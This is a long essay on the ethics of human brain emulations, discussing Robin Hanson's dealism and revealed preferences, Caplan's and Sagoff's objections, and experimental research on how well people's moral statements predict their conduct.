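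Another difficulty with the lost-afternoon attitude is that it makes whether switching off the copy counts as a death depend on whether Nora survives. If a fire destroyed her and all her backups at four o'clock, the copy would be all that remained of her, and switching it off at five would be a death on anybody's account. But the fire would have changed nothing about the copy itself. Someone with the relaxed attitude can reply that what matters is whether Nora carries on somewhere, which is also what matters when people restore a backup. But the copy wants to carry on itself, just as much when Nora is safe at home as when she isn't.

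The morning's signature may be enough to bind the copy to financial obligations. Hanson's Extropy essay suggests that lenders could lend to a family of copies as a whole, and that courts could hold every copy responsible for what any one of them did, with insurance to cover the fines. If Nora had borrowed to pay for the copy's hardware, it would be fair to expect the copy to help repay the loan, since it remembers taking it out and has used the hardware. But the signature can't bind the copy to being killed, because even an adult who can commit herself to a mortgage can't commit herself to letting somebody kill her.

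One participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion suggested treating each family of copies as a single citizen with one vote, free to run its affairs even as a dictatorship. The participant thought this might be fair because the copies had made their choices before they split. A critic asked how a law that let a family kill its members could stop it from abusing them. The critic also saw a problem with legal protection, because if a copy can always appeal to the law, nobody can commit in advance to an arrangement in which one copy gains and another loses.

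Nora would then have no reliable way of getting her afternoon off, but that loss seems small compared with the copy's life. If copies could refuse at five, firms would mostly make them when there was also work for them on Tuesday.

Sometimes other people also have a stake in whether a copy is ended. In his talk, Hanson imagines a government that wants to go to war for secret reasons. A copy of a doubtful citizen goes into a safe, hears the reasons, and tells the original only whether they are good. If that copy then asked to leave, releasing it would expose the secret.

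The firm might do better to save the copy's state at five and stop running it, much as the discussion proposed for copies waiting to set up on their own. Storage would presumably cost far less than running the copy, and it would also protect a government's secret and keep Nora's desk clear. A copy that feared dying might accept this if it trusted somebody to restart it. One that wanted to see its friends that evening probably wouldn't, and some of those friends might be gone if nobody restarted it for thirty years.

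## Do people want what their moral talk says?

Suppose a newspaper reports that Nora's firm switches off copies who ask to keep running. Most readers say this is wrong, and thousands sign a petition. A rival firm promises never to end a copy against its will and charges 5% more for its contracts, but hardly any clients move to it. Anyone who wants present people's values to govern how firms treat ems has to decide whether to look for those values in the petition or in the clients' choice of firm.

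Hanson would judge what people want by what they pay for. In *Unwanted Morality*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he responds to the old complaint that economists neglect morality. He thinks economists give morality about as much weight as people want it to have, and that moral philosophers give it more.

### One want among several

Hanson groups economists with lawyers, doctors and financial planners, who mostly tell people how to get what they want, rather than with parents, teachers, preachers and activists, who mostly tell people what is right. He grants that people want to be moral, but they also want other things, and they often choose those when the two conflict. An economist who infers people's wants from their choices will therefore find that people care about morality, but less than their talk suggests.

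Hanson's example is the climate. He is willing to suppose that nobody has a right to pollute nature, and that everybody ought to care a great deal about wildlife and distant generations. In that case, people should cut carbon dioxide emissions drastically and at once, and an economist who recommended only a modest tax would deserve condemnation. But Hanson says that people don't want the drastic cuts, because they don't in fact care much about wildlife or distant generations, "even if we should care more". The modest tax reflects how much they do care.

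He thinks public debate sounds different because people want to appear more moral than they want to be. They can do this with little sacrifice by backing moral policies when their support is unlikely to change the outcome. Suppose a strict climate law would cost a voter $1,000, and her vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether it passes. Voting for the law costs her, on average, a tenth of a cent. She might do it from conviction or because it feels good, and nobody could tell which from the vote. This is a good reason not to infer much from her vote, but it doesn't show that she would refuse to pay the $1,000.

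Several readers objected in the comments on Overcoming Bias. One said that people who fall short morally usually blame constraints, such as buying cruelly produced meat because money is tight. Hanson answered that anyone could see what other optional things they buy and infer that they want those more than humane meat. The same reader also pointed out that people condemn selfishness in public, and Hanson said this was consistent with their wanting to appear moral.

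The answer about budgets is convincing, because it names something people could have given up and didn't. The answer about condemnation is weaker, since sincere people would condemn selfishness too. The philosopher Mark Sagoff, a longtime critic of economists, makes a similar but more general complaint in *Environmental Economics*, that economists can reconcile any choice with any preference. A woman who gives to charity, for instance, may be generous or may be buying herself a "warm glow".

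Another reader asked Hanson whether people could endorse their less moral choices on reflection. If they could not, the reader said, they were irrational by their own standards. Hanson replied that people knowingly act against what they have most reason to do, and that "we expect to and intend to continue this behavior". A third reader said that he expected to continue but did not intend to.

That distinction matters for anyone who infers wants from choices. A smoker who expects to smoke tomorrow but hopes she won't hasn't shown by smoking that she cares little about her health. Hanson says economists can allow for mistakes. But they would first have to decide whether smoking was a mistake or what she really wanted, and they can't do that from her choices alone.

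### Dealism and the Pareto frontier

Hanson calls his approach to policy advice dealism. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he compares economists with gardeners and hairstylists, who give useful advice without being experts on ethics. Unless a client asks for something else, they assume she wants help getting what she wants. Economists do the same for large groups by finding deals, which Hanson says requires no ethical claims.

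A good deal brings people to what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where nobody can get more of what they want without somebody else getting less. Say Maria, who plays the trumpet, shares a flat with Tom, a nurse who works nights. They disagree about when she may practise and who should cook. Each gives four possible arrangements a score out of ten:

| Arrangement | Maria | Tom |
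|---|---|---|
| Maria practises in the morning, while Tom sleeps | 5 | 2 |
| Maria never practises at home | 2 | 5 |
| Maria practises after Tom leaves for work, and she cooks | 6 | 8 |
| Maria practises after Tom leaves for work, and he cooks | 8 | 6 |

If the flatmates are on the first or second plan, both would gain by switching to evening practice, whoever cooks. Both evening plans are on the frontier, because changing the cook helps one flatmate and hurts the other. An adviser can tell Maria and Tom to stop arguing about mornings, but she can't tell them who should cook. Hanson accepts in *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy*, on Overcoming Bias, that people will still have to bargain over their place on the frontier.

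Maria may believe she ought to cook because Tom has the harder job. The adviser counts this belief as one of her wants and gives it the same weight she does when she chooses.

Hanson claims only that Maria and Tom would each like a better deal, so each has a reason to listen to somebody who can find one. He doesn't add, as a preference utilitarian would, that it is morally right to give people more of what they want. He also separates dealism from contractarianism, the theory that moral rules get their authority from agreement.

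Hanson sees hypocrisy as a serious obstacle. People like policy debates to be about morality because this makes them look as if they care a lot about it, and they may want advisers who keep up the pretence. He suggests that economists could talk about morals while still aiming to get people what they want. Since each person has little influence on policy, he expects people to favour policies that make their group look moral to its allies while getting the group what it wants.

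A dealist advising the clients of Nora's firm might therefore recommend a certificate saying that every copy had consented to its ending. The firm could earn the certificate by having Nora sign a form each morning. Each copy would still stop at five, but clients would get cheap contracts and a humane reputation.

### Talk about the distant future

In *Choices*, the chapter of *The Age of Em* on how to evaluate that world, Hanson applies the same suspicion to people who say that warmth and honesty matter most in a distant future. He thinks people consider the far future abstractly, and that abstract thinking partly serves to make a good impression. People show that they respect ordinary social norms now by asking whether future people will keep them. He adds that many people care so little about anything beyond the near future that how the em era turns out doesn't matter to them.

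If he is right, someone could sincerely call the em world monstrous but be unwilling to give up a weekend to prevent it. Whether a government banned emulation or did nothing could then depend on whether it went by her words or her conduct.

People's conduct is a poor guide to what they want for ems. Shops sell cruelly produced meat beside the kinder sort, so a shopper's choice is evidence of how much she cares about animals. But nobody has had the chance to buy or refuse an em's work, and very few things a person can do today would affect how ems live in a hundred years. Someone who has made no sacrifice for ems may not care about them, or may not know of one that would help. An economist who ignores what people say about the distant future has very little other evidence of what they want from it.

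Hanson's explanation also fits some critics better than others. Scott Alexander grants that ems would be law-abiding and content, and he calls his own values provincial. Someone trying to show respect for social norms would probably not say these things. He objects that the ems would have lost most of what he thinks makes life worth having.

### What to say to a cruel person

Hanson did once defend a moral principle, that it is usually fine for people to do what they want in order to get what they want. In Overcoming Bias' *Minimal Morality*, he compares moral theory to fitting a curve to data points, where the more error one expects in the data, the simpler the curve should be. He expects a great deal of error in moral intuitions because they depend heavily on how someone describes a case and differ between people and between cultures. He therefore looks for the simplest pattern and finds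 it in mundane cases, such as picking up a pencil you dropped and want back, or scratching an itch when nobody minds. Even rules against lying fit the pattern fairly well, since people usually defend them by saying that lies harm the deceived more than they benefit the liar.

Caplan replied in *Hanson on Morality*, on his blog Bet On It, that this was the least plausible moral principle since "Might makes right". He argued that people always do what they want, so everything depends on when doing so *isn't* fine. Presumably it isn't fine when it stops other people from getting what they want, but some people want to stop others. Caplan thought Hanson could say only three things to Hitler or Hannibal Lecter: "Let's make a deal," "I don't want that," or "OK".

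Hanson answered that he had been discussing which outcomes are good and had set aside which actions are right. He said that wanting to frustrate someone else's wants is also a want, and that an economist can weigh it like any other.

Caplan had objected to weighing preferences by what people would pay to satisfy them. *The Common Sense Case for Liberty*, his opening statement at a 2009 debate with Hanson, imagines six trillion Nazis who would each pay $1 for the Holocaust to happen, and six million Jews who would each pay $100,000 to prevent it. The Nazis would pay $6 trillion and the Jews $600 billion, so by this measure the Holocaust would produce a surplus of $5.4 trillion. In his other example, a slave trader owns 10,000 penniless orphans, and the only possible buyer is a millionaire called Hannibal who wants to eat them.

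Ems could be in the position of either the Nazis or the orphans. If a trillion ems would each pay $1 for something that eight billion humans would each pay $100 to prevent, the ems would win by $200 billion. But one em with no savings couldn't outbid a human who would pay $10 to watch it suffer.

Hanson estimates that true morality is close to economic efficiency, without claiming to be sure, because he doesn't trust the evidence enough to estimate anything much different. Caplan (2009) would instead start from moral judgements he is sure of, such as that it would be wrong to walk over and punch Hanson, and generalise cautiously from them. Caplan's argument is stronger. It is reasonable to doubt people's intuitions about obscure cases, but nearly everyone is at least as certain that the Holocaust was wrong as that moral theory resembles curve-fitting.

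A reader on Overcoming Bias pointed out that fitting a simple curve to moral intuitions corrects for random error but not for bias. If most people care too little about those who are unlike them, the curve will reflect that bias, and ems are among those most likely to be harmed by it.

A dealist could refuse to discuss the Nazis, because dealism doesn't rank outcomes as morally better or worse. Hanson says economists needn't accept every client, so an economist could decline to advise Hannibal. But dealism gives her no reason to decline except that she doesn't want to help him, which is one of the three replies Caplan already allowed.

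### Deals that find no takers

In a 2012 Econlib post, Caplan attacked dealism on practical grounds. He wrote that Hanson had spent decades proposing unconventional deals that nobody had adopted, and that Hanson kept telling possible customers what was wrong with their attitudes, which no estate agent would do. He also thought people often had better ways to get what they wanted, including persuasion, moralising, trickery and bullying. He argued that Catholics would be baffled if the Pope tried to bargain with them over abortion, but millions listen when he tells them it is wrong. Caplan suspected that Hanson's real reasons for being a dealist were moral, because Hanson seemed to think it wrong to fight somebody who offers a reasonable deal.

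In *What Is Econ Advice?*, Hanson agreed that deals aren't the only way to get things and that they work better for some people than others. But he thought people made many deals without noticing. For example, someone in a hurry who asks to go ahead in a queue is offering deference and a future favour in return. He added that his work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, had led some companies to make changes that benefited everyone involved.

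Hanson also offered to bet that at least 25% of economists would describe their policy advice as helping groups find deals if the only other choices were arguing about morals and showing off. Caplan replied on Econlib (2012) that he expected about 80% to choose deals from that list, but only because Hanson had left out popular answers. If economists could also choose "social welfare" or "smart partisanship", he expected 50% to pick social welfare and only 20% to pick deals.

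The unsold deals are weak evidence about what people want. They may have gone unsold because people care more about morality than Hanson thinks, because he is bad at selling them, or, as he would say, because people dislike having their hypocrisy exposed. The Pope is a better example for Caplan's purposes, because the Pope's moral talk evidently changes what people do. That should rarely happen if moral talk were only for show.

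Hanson's own talk also seems to change what people want. Caplan argued on Econlib (2015) that Hanson had failed as a dealist but succeeded as a moralist, because he had probably changed the moral convictions of hundreds of people. One of them, Fabio Rojas, wrote in the comments that he used to think it reprehensible to bet on events such as terrorist attacks, and that Hanson had persuaded him it could be praiseworthy. Any earlier measurement of Rojas's wants would then have been out of date. Likewise, people might give up more or less for ems after hearing a good argument than they would today.

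### The shopper and the voter

In a 1981 essay, *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima*, Sagoff cheerfully admits to the conduct Hanson describes. He speeds on the highway but wants the police to enforce the speed limit. He buys drinks in disposable bottles and urges his state senator to ban them. He loves his car, hates the bus, and votes for candidates who promise to tax petrol to pay for public transport. His car leaks oil wherever he parks it, and it has an "Ecology Now" sticker.

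Hanson would presumably say that the sticker was for show and the leak revealed how much Sagoff cared. Sagoff denies that he is giving two reports of the same preference. As a consumer he tries to get what he wants for himself, and as a citizen he judges what would be best for the community. That judgment may be wrong, and other people can give him reasons to change it. He thinks asking what people would pay is as absurd a way to decide whether a country should have racial segregation as it is to decide whether three is the square root of six.

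Sagoff also notes that economists defend their own principles with arguments. When an economist says that policy should be efficient, nobody asks how much he would pay to make it so. Sagoff asks why workers who say that their factory should be safe should have to name a price.

Self-interest can explain part of Sagoff's behaviour without a theory of citizenship. Suppose a town has 1,000 households, and returning bottles costs each one $10 a year in time and trouble. Each household that returns its bottles makes the streets slightly cleaner, which is worth two cents to every household. A household that returns its bottles when nobody else does spends $10 and gains two cents. If a law makes everyone do it, each household spends $10 and gains $20. Even a perfectly selfish resident should therefore throw his bottles away and campaign for the law.

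So failing to act alone is consistent with wanting a rule that binds everybody. Hanson can accept this, since the bottle law is the kind of deal a dealist looks for. But it makes what people do by themselves weaker evidence of which policies they want. Carbon emissions are a similar case. Someone who flies on holiday may still want a high tax on everybody's flights, including her own. A client who stays with Nora's firm may be afraid of paying 5% more than her competitors, and might gladly support a law that made her and her competitors all pay it.

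The bottle example doesn't cover everything Sagoff cares about. He applauds the Endangered Species Act, although he says he has no earthly use for the Colorado squawfish. A law that protects the fish brings him no benefit he could have paid for. Hanson would still count the fish among Sagoff's wants and ask what he would give up for it.

Sagoff gives up almost nothing by voting for the fish, but societies do sometimes pay for such judgements. In 1970 the United States Congress passed a workplace safety law, and in 1981 the Supreme Court held that officials setting limits on cotton dust under it didn't have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs, because Congress had chosen to put workers' safety first. Sagoff treats the law as a judgement about what kind of society people wanted. Textile companies paid for the limits, and their customers presumably did too, so this is some evidence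 against the idea that people support moral policies mainly when their support will have no consequences. Hanson could answer that few voters knew what the law would cost them. A better test of what people want for ems would be a vote on a law with an honest estimate of its cost, though any single voter would still have little effect on the result.

### Not wanting to know

Economists often treat a moral scruple as one more preference. On that view, refusing grapes because their growers exploit farm workers is much like refusing them because they taste bad. In *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases* (1995), the economist Matthew Rabin proposed that a scruple can instead work as a constraint, a rule that stops people from getting what they want and that they would gladly evade.

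In his model, eating the grapes gives pleasure *v* and causes a harm of size 1 with probability *q*. A person with a moral preference gets *v − q* from eating, so she eats if *q* is no greater than *v*. A person with a moral constraint eats only if *q* is no greater than some limit *y*, and she then gets the whole of *v*. If *y* equals *v*, the two make the same choice at every level of *q*, so nobody could tell them apart by watching whether they eat.

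The two people differ in what they want to find out. Suppose *v* and *y* are both 0.4, and both people think there is a 30% chance that the grapes cause harm, so both eat them. Then somebody offers them a free report that will settle the question. Without it, the person with the preference expects 0.4 − 0.3, or 0.1. With it, she would eat the grapes only if they turned out to be harmless, which gives 0.7 × 0.4, or 0.28, so she reads it. The person with the constraint already expects 0.4, because her rule allows the grapes at 30%. Reading the report would lower that to 0.28, so she doesn't read it. If she had started at 50%, her rule would have forbidden the grapes, and she would have been eager to read the report, hoping to learn that she could eat them.

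Hanson mentions the idea that moral beliefs can make people behave morally even when they don't want to, but he prefers to describe this as a revealed preference for being moral. Rabin's model shows that the two descriptions differ in substance. A client of Nora's firm may never ask what happens to copies at five o'clock because she knows the answer would oblige her to change firms. Her conduct looks like indifference, but an indifferent client would have no reason to avoid the subject. If the law made firms print on each invoice how many copies had asked to keep running, she might leave.

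Rabin takes no position on how strongly morality influences behaviour, so his model doesn't refute Hanson's claim that people want morality only moderately. The model also assumes that people don't hold themselves fully responsible for what they avoid learning. Someone who thought it was wrong to leave the report unread would behave much like the person with the preference.

Rabin suggests that people judge better if they work out their principles before they know where their interests lie, because later they will be looking for excuses. People can still do this for ems, since nobody yet owns one or depends on cheap em labour. Hanson distrusts talk about the distant future because the speaker has so little at stake, but that also means she has little to gain by deceiving herself. People who say now that it would be wrong to end a copy against its will may not be willing to make sacrifices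 for that principle, but they are probably thinking about it more fairly than they would if they employed a thousand copies.

### Who is party to the deal

Maria and Tom's evening plans don't take account of Mrs Oduya, who lives downstairs and goes to bed early. If she can complain to the landlord, they will have to include her in the deal. If Tom is fond of her, her sleep is one of the things he wants. Otherwise dealism gives them no reason to consider her.

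An em that nobody has made yet is in a weaker position than Mrs Oduya, because it can't complain, pay or refuse. Its interests affect the deal only if somebody negotiating it cares about them. A woman who volunteers for a scan may insist that her copies have free evenings, but a lender could choose a volunteer who doesn't.

The blogger at Bayesian Investor, whose view is close to Hanson's, openly accepts this consequence, though he treats dealism as a moral system and Hanson doesn't. People have few dealings with animals, and fewer with anyone who will be born millions of years from now, so he thinks they have only "tiny incentives" to include either in their morality. He uses this to explain why cruelty to cats upsets more people than cruelty to pigs. He also concedes that if slaves in 1800 had too little influence to offer a way out of slavery, dealism wouldn't have provided one. But he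 thinks rival theories would have done no better unless they could persuade people to act on them, and he notes that some people with no direct interest in slavery helped runaways.

Once ems exist, they would probably do better than pigs, because they could sell or withhold their work. But the Pareto frontier includes some very unequal deals. If an em will stop running unless it finds work by Friday, both it and the employer may prefer a subsistence wage to no agreement. Any pay rise would come out of the employer's profits, so a dealist adviser would have no grounds to criticise the contract.

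Ems with little to bargain with therefore depend almost entirely on how much other people care about them. Caplan, who doubts that ems would feel anything, expects people to care very little. If Hanson is right that people care about distant generations less than they say, ems can't expect much from a dealist either. If Sagoff and Rabin are right, people may be willing to protect ems through laws they would not obey if no one else did, or after learning facts they would rather not know.

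### Advice judged in advance or afterwards

Dealism has a further difficulty when advice changes what people want. Hanson says that clients can choose an adviser by whether they like the outcomes they now expect from her advice, or they can choose the one whose past clients seem most pleased with the results.

The two methods favor different advice. Suppose Leila asks whether to have herself emulated and let an engineer make the em fonder of drafting contracts. She dislikes the idea of living for contracts, but the em would almost certainly be delighted. Her adviser should tell her not to do it if she will judge the advice in advance, but to go ahead if the em will judge it afterwards. The first method applies Leila's present values and the second relies on retrospective endorsement, so Hanson's distinction is a small version of the dispute about whose values should govern the em era.

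In a note he added in April 2023, Hanson applied the distinction to agents who make deals for other people. An agent could propose deals for her clients to accept or reject, or she could make the deals herself and let the clients decide later whether to keep her. He reported a poll in which people preferred the second arrangement by two to one.

This gives only slight support to letting ems have the final word. It makes sense to judge a financial adviser by results, because her clients learn how their investments did and usually still want money. The poll's respondents may have been picturing an agent like that, not one who could change what they wanted. An agent with that power could most easily keep her job by making her clients easy to please.

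With ems, an adviser could also create the clients who would judge her. Replacing her would come too late, because a government that regretted the em era would still have the ems after dismissing its advisers.

Hanson says people show what changes they want in themselves by how they choose their advisers, so the earlier self decides whether to be judged by the later one. He doesn't say which method people ought to use. Leila could sensibly judge her accountant by last year's tax bill and still insist on judging in advance anyone who proposed to change what she loves.

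## What studies show about moral talk and conduct

Psychologists and economists have tested parts of Hanson's claim that people want morality less than they say. Their experiments didn't involve emulations, but they give some idea of how well people's answers to moral questions predict their behavior.

### A kinder society in 2050

Hanson's suspicion of talk about the distant future draws on *Collective futures* (Bain, Hornsey and colleagues, 2013). In its eight small studies, a total of 595 participants imagined society in 2050 after some change. In three studies, society had limited climate change, relaxed abortion laws or legalised marijuana. In the other five, a religious group had become more powerful. Participants rated how that society would differ from today's in crime, disease, technology and education, and in its members' values, warmth, honesty and competence. The researchers compared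 these ratings with participants' present attitudes to the change and their intentions to act on it.

People tended to support a change if they expected it to make others warmer and more moral. This expectation predicted support more consistently than any other once the researchers controlled for the rest. People also tended to favour changes they thought would reduce problems such as crime and poverty, but this link disappeared after the researchers controlled for warmth and morality. Expectations about ambition, wealth and freedom hardly mattered.

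In *What About The Future Matters?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson concluded that people "hardly care at all" about future poverty, suicide or disease. He thought this fit his view that talk about the distant future is mostly for show.

The results don't support a claim that strong. Suppose a woman wants fewer murders and thinks kind people commit fewer of them. She will also rate a society with fewer murders as kinder. If the researchers then hold her kindness rating fixed, her concern about murder may seem not to matter, although it was why she wanted kindness. One of Hanson's readers on Overcoming Bias similarly complained that the categories overlapped. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who already favours legal marijuana may picture a society of marijuana smokers as friendly. And the ratings predicted support for particular reforms, not what people would most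 want a future society to have. Hanson disliked the statistics and noted that the studies covered only a few changes, many of them religious.

Even if people do care mostly about kindness, these studies don't establish whether that concern is sincere or for show. Researchers could test this by comparing anonymous answers with answers that participants' friends would see. If the interest in kindness were for show, it should be weaker in the anonymous answers.

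Scott Alexander's reaction also raises a doubt about how Hanson uses the finding. If people judged the future by its warmth and morality, Hanson's forecast of agreeable, law-abiding ems should reassure anyone who believed it, but it didn't reassure Alexander.

### Paying to spare a stranger pain

FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, compared what people said they would do for a stranger with what others did. They gave each of 20 volunteers £20 and introduced them to someone who was about to receive a series of 20 electric shocks. Before each shock, the volunteer could spend up to £1 to weaken it, and a full pound cancelled it. At the end, the volunteer could multiply whatever was left by a random number between 1 and 10, so a person who paid nothing might leave with £200. The volunteers had felt a mild sample shock themselves, and they watched the stranger's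 hand react over a video link. (The stranger was working with the experimenters and the video was a recording, but the shocks in it were real.)

Another 26 people read a short description of the situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average. Only 7% said they would keep anything. The volunteers with real money kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. The researchers had asked 88 people to predict the result, and 74% expected people to treat the stranger better when the shocks were real.

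This fits Hanson's claim well, including the often overlooked part that people do want to be moral to some extent. The volunteers spent an average of £7.48 on someone they had just met. If every multiplier was equally likely, each pound they kept was worth £5.50 on average, so they gave up about £41 in expected winnings.

A follow-up experiment makes the explanation less obvious. FeldmanHall and colleagues took 15 people through almost the whole procedure, including the meeting and the sample shock, but told them to imagine the money and the shocks. These people "kept" about as much as the volunteers with real money. Two less vivid versions gave results in between. In one, 18 people made the 20 decisions on a computer without meeting anybody, and in the other, 63 people read a longer description.

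The 15 people with imaginary money were less generous than the first readers, though neither group stood to lose real money. It therefore seems more likely that the first readers were generous because the short description failed to bring the temptation to mind, and not only because generosity was free. The description also gave them just two choices, spending their £20 to stop all the shocks or keeping it at the other person's expense, so it left out the compromises that real volunteers chose. However, the 15 had another reason to keep the money, because they knew that nobody would be hurt.

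The petition against switching off Nora's copies resembles the short description because it is about whether something is wrong and doesn't mention the price of contracts. If a survey showed clients a year of invoices, with and without the 5% surcharge, their answers would probably be less noble, but they would be more useful for predicting what clients would do.

### Flipping a coin in private

*In a Very Different Voice*, by the psychologist C. Daniel Batson (1997), reports three small experiments on people who could look fair without being fair. Each of the 80 female undergraduates had to divide two tasks between herself and another participant. One task offered a chance of a reward, and the other was boring. When the instructions didn't mention morality, 16 of 20 gave themselves the better task.

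In another of the experiments, the instructions suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants did so, and nine of them ended up with the better task, as did nine of the ten who did not flip. The chance of a fair coin favouring the flipper in at least nine of ten flips is about 1%. If five of the ten flippers lost, as one would expect, four of those five took the better task anyway.

Later experiments gave similar results, with 85–90% of the people who flipped the coin getting the better task. They also felt prouder and less guilty than people who had taken it without flipping. In *Moral hypocrisy*, Batson, Thompson and Chen found no support for the idea that this was because some of them had won the flip honestly.

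When Batson's team labelled the coin clearly in *Moral Hypocrisy* (1999), the results were still unfair, so confusion about which side meant what cannot be the whole explanation. Making participants more self-aware, so that they compared their behaviour with their standards, did help, but only if the experimenters had drawn attention to moral standards beforehand. Otherwise, self-awareness led people to adjust their standards to fit their behaviour, and they acted less morally.

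Batson (2008) concluded in *Moral masquerades* that he and his colleagues had found little evidence that people want to be moral, and considerable evidence that they want to appear moral. This closely matches Hanson's view. Still, the coin flippers who became fair when they thought about their standards must have cared about those standards in some way, even if only to protect their self-image. They resemble Rabin's grape-eater, who would stop eating grapes if she read the report. The finding that people bend their standards after the fact also supports Rabin's advice to settle on principles early.

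Research on hypocrisy has a mixed record of replication. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, used a task like Batson's with 211 people and a rigged draw. People in a neutral mood showed less hypocrisy when their minds were busy with another task, which suggests that excusing oneself takes some mental effort. But other well-known findings have failed to replicate. Robertson and colleagues (2024), in *Preregistered Replication and Extension of “Moral Hypocrisy”*, ran two experiments with about 600 Americans each to test whether people forgive wrongdoing more readily in members of their own group. FORRT's replication atlas, in *Moral Hypocrisy*, lists this as a failed replication. In the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants tested whether people cheat less after recalling the Ten Commandments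 and found that they did not. Neither failure concerns Batson's coin experiments, but his samples were small, so a large independent test would be welcome.

Hypocrites may also be sincere. In *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* (Contreras-Huerta, Yu and colleagues, 2025), 61 people chose between more money for themselves and fewer shocks for a stranger. At least a week later, they rated how blameworthy the harmful choices were, without knowing that these were the choices they had faced. By the researchers' measure, 97% were hypocritical to some degree, but the measure counted anyone who was at all likely to choose the harm and blamed others for it even slightly. An earlier analysis of the same data found that the more hypocritical people had felt more guilt and conflict when choosing. They were also less willing to squeeze a handle hard to earn money for a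 stranger, though about as willing as the others to do it for themselves. So they may believe the principles they preach but dislike the effort of acting on them.

### Choices with nothing to gain

In the coin and shock experiments, participants profited by behaving badly. Other experiments remove the profit and test whether people's answers to moral dilemmas match their choices.

Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. A machine would deliver a very painful shock to the five mice after 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. (The machine never delivered any shock.) Another 83 students only read about this choice, and 34% of them said they wouldn't press the button. Only 16% of the students in the room didn't press it.

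It isn't clear which group was more moral. A utilitarian would say the students in the room behaved better than the readers, because more of them chose the option with less total pain, while someone who thinks it is wrong to hurt an innocent creature even to save others would say they behaved worse. Self-interest doesn't explain why the students' actions differed from the readers' answers.

The students had also answered a set of standard moral dilemmas beforehand. Their answers predicted how uncomfortable they felt about the mice and how much they doubted their decision, but did not detectably predict the decision. Critics pointed out that the answers might have predicted real and imaginary decisions equally well, since the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that their experiment was far too small to settle this. On average,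 the students thought it slightly more likely than not that no shock would come, so some of them may have treated the real choice as partly imaginary.

In a later study by Bostyn's team, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether to let two people receive painful shocks or direct the pain to a third person. This time the shocks were real. Participants' earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted their choices, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. Some had reasons that the standard dilemmas leave out, such as that the two people had each other for company.

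Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, replaced the people on the tracks of the usual trolley problem with other participants' $1 bonuses. The 301 participants had answered life-and-death versions four or five years earlier. Those who had always chosen the fewest deaths were more likely to destroy the fewest bonuses. The earlier answers predicted behavior after a rather impressive length of time, although the stakes were tiny and the deciders' own bonuses were safe.

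These experiments suggest that people's moral statements somewhat predict what they will do when they have nothing to lose. They don't test Hanson's claim very directly, which is that people drop their morals when something else they want gets in the way. They are more relevant to a juror or a civil servant deciding how an owner may treat an em than to the owner.

### More honest than they expected

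People sometimes behave better than they say they will. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, researchers gave some participants a chance to cheat on a mathematics task and asked others to predict whether they themselves would cheat in that situation. The first group cheated much less than the second group predicted they would. The first group also showed more physical signs of emotional arousal, which the researchers thought helped explain their honesty.

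Bø and Sjåstad (2024), in *Revisiting the moral forecasting error*, repeated the experiment online with 1,839 Canadians and then 1,381 Americans. Both times, people cheated less than others had forecast for themselves, by about 0.7 standard deviations, a fairly large difference. But when the Canadians did a different task that tempted them to lie, the forecasts were about right.

People predicted that they would cheat more than people actually do, which would be odd if they mainly wanted to look good. They may have been trying to be realistic or modest. But they expected others to cheat much more than they would, so they may still have flattered themselves.

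Someone who predicts today that she would happily profit from ems could likewise find, on meeting one, that she can't. Or she could keep the money, like FeldmanHall's readers. The experiments don't yet explain when people are too pessimistic or too optimistic about themselves. An em's employer would also differ from both groups because she would face the temptation every day for years.

### What people say they would pay

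Economists have measured a similar gap by asking some people what they would pay for something, such as a nature reserve, and having others actually pay. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (James Murphy and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 such studies, which gave 83 comparisons. In the median comparison, the stated amount was 1.35 times the amount paid, and in some the ratio was far higher.

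By that median, clients who said they would pay 6.75% more to a firm that never ended copies against their will would actually pay about 5% more. That would be enough to keep the humane firm in business, so a typical gap wouldn't make the clients' talk worthless. But there is no good reason to expect the typical gap for ems, because the comparisons varied a great deal and covered things that people could at least picture buying.

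People also overstate what they would pay for ordinary goods for themselves, such as a box of strawberries. Exaggerating this doesn't make them look virtuous, so at least some of the gap between what people say and what they do must come from carelessness about imaginary money rather than moral display. The same carelessness could affect the survey about living longer in poverty, since nobody had to take the drug.

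### What people say about uploading

Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) ran four studies, reported in *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, that asked 952 participants how they morally judged transferring a person's mind to a computer. People who valued purity more, or who were more easily disgusted by sexual matters, condemned it more. People who were anxious about death or knew a lot of science fiction were more accepting.

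The effect of science fiction on people's answers suggests that many were judging whatever the word "upload" brought to mind. Someone who has read novels about happy digital explorers and someone new to the idea may give opposite answers without disagreeing about any principle. A person who condemns uploading in a questionnaire might still accept it for a dying husband.

The Sentience Institute runs AIMS, a survey of Americans' attitudes to artificial minds. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, in *World-Making for a Future with Sentient AI*, used nationally representative answers from 2021 and 2023 to study what people expected of a future in which sentient AI was widespread. Using the same survey, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues (2025) reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* that 69% of respondents in 2023 supported banning sentient AI and 38% supported legal rights for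 it.

If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% of them wanted both to ban the creation of such minds and to give them rights. These positions can be consistent, since someone can think that nobody should create them but that the law should protect any that are created.

These answers concern sentient AI in general, and people might feel differently about a copy of a particular human being. The word "sentient" also assumes that the software has feelings, which Caplan disputes. Someone could support rights for any software that feels, then deny that an em asking for those rights felt anything.

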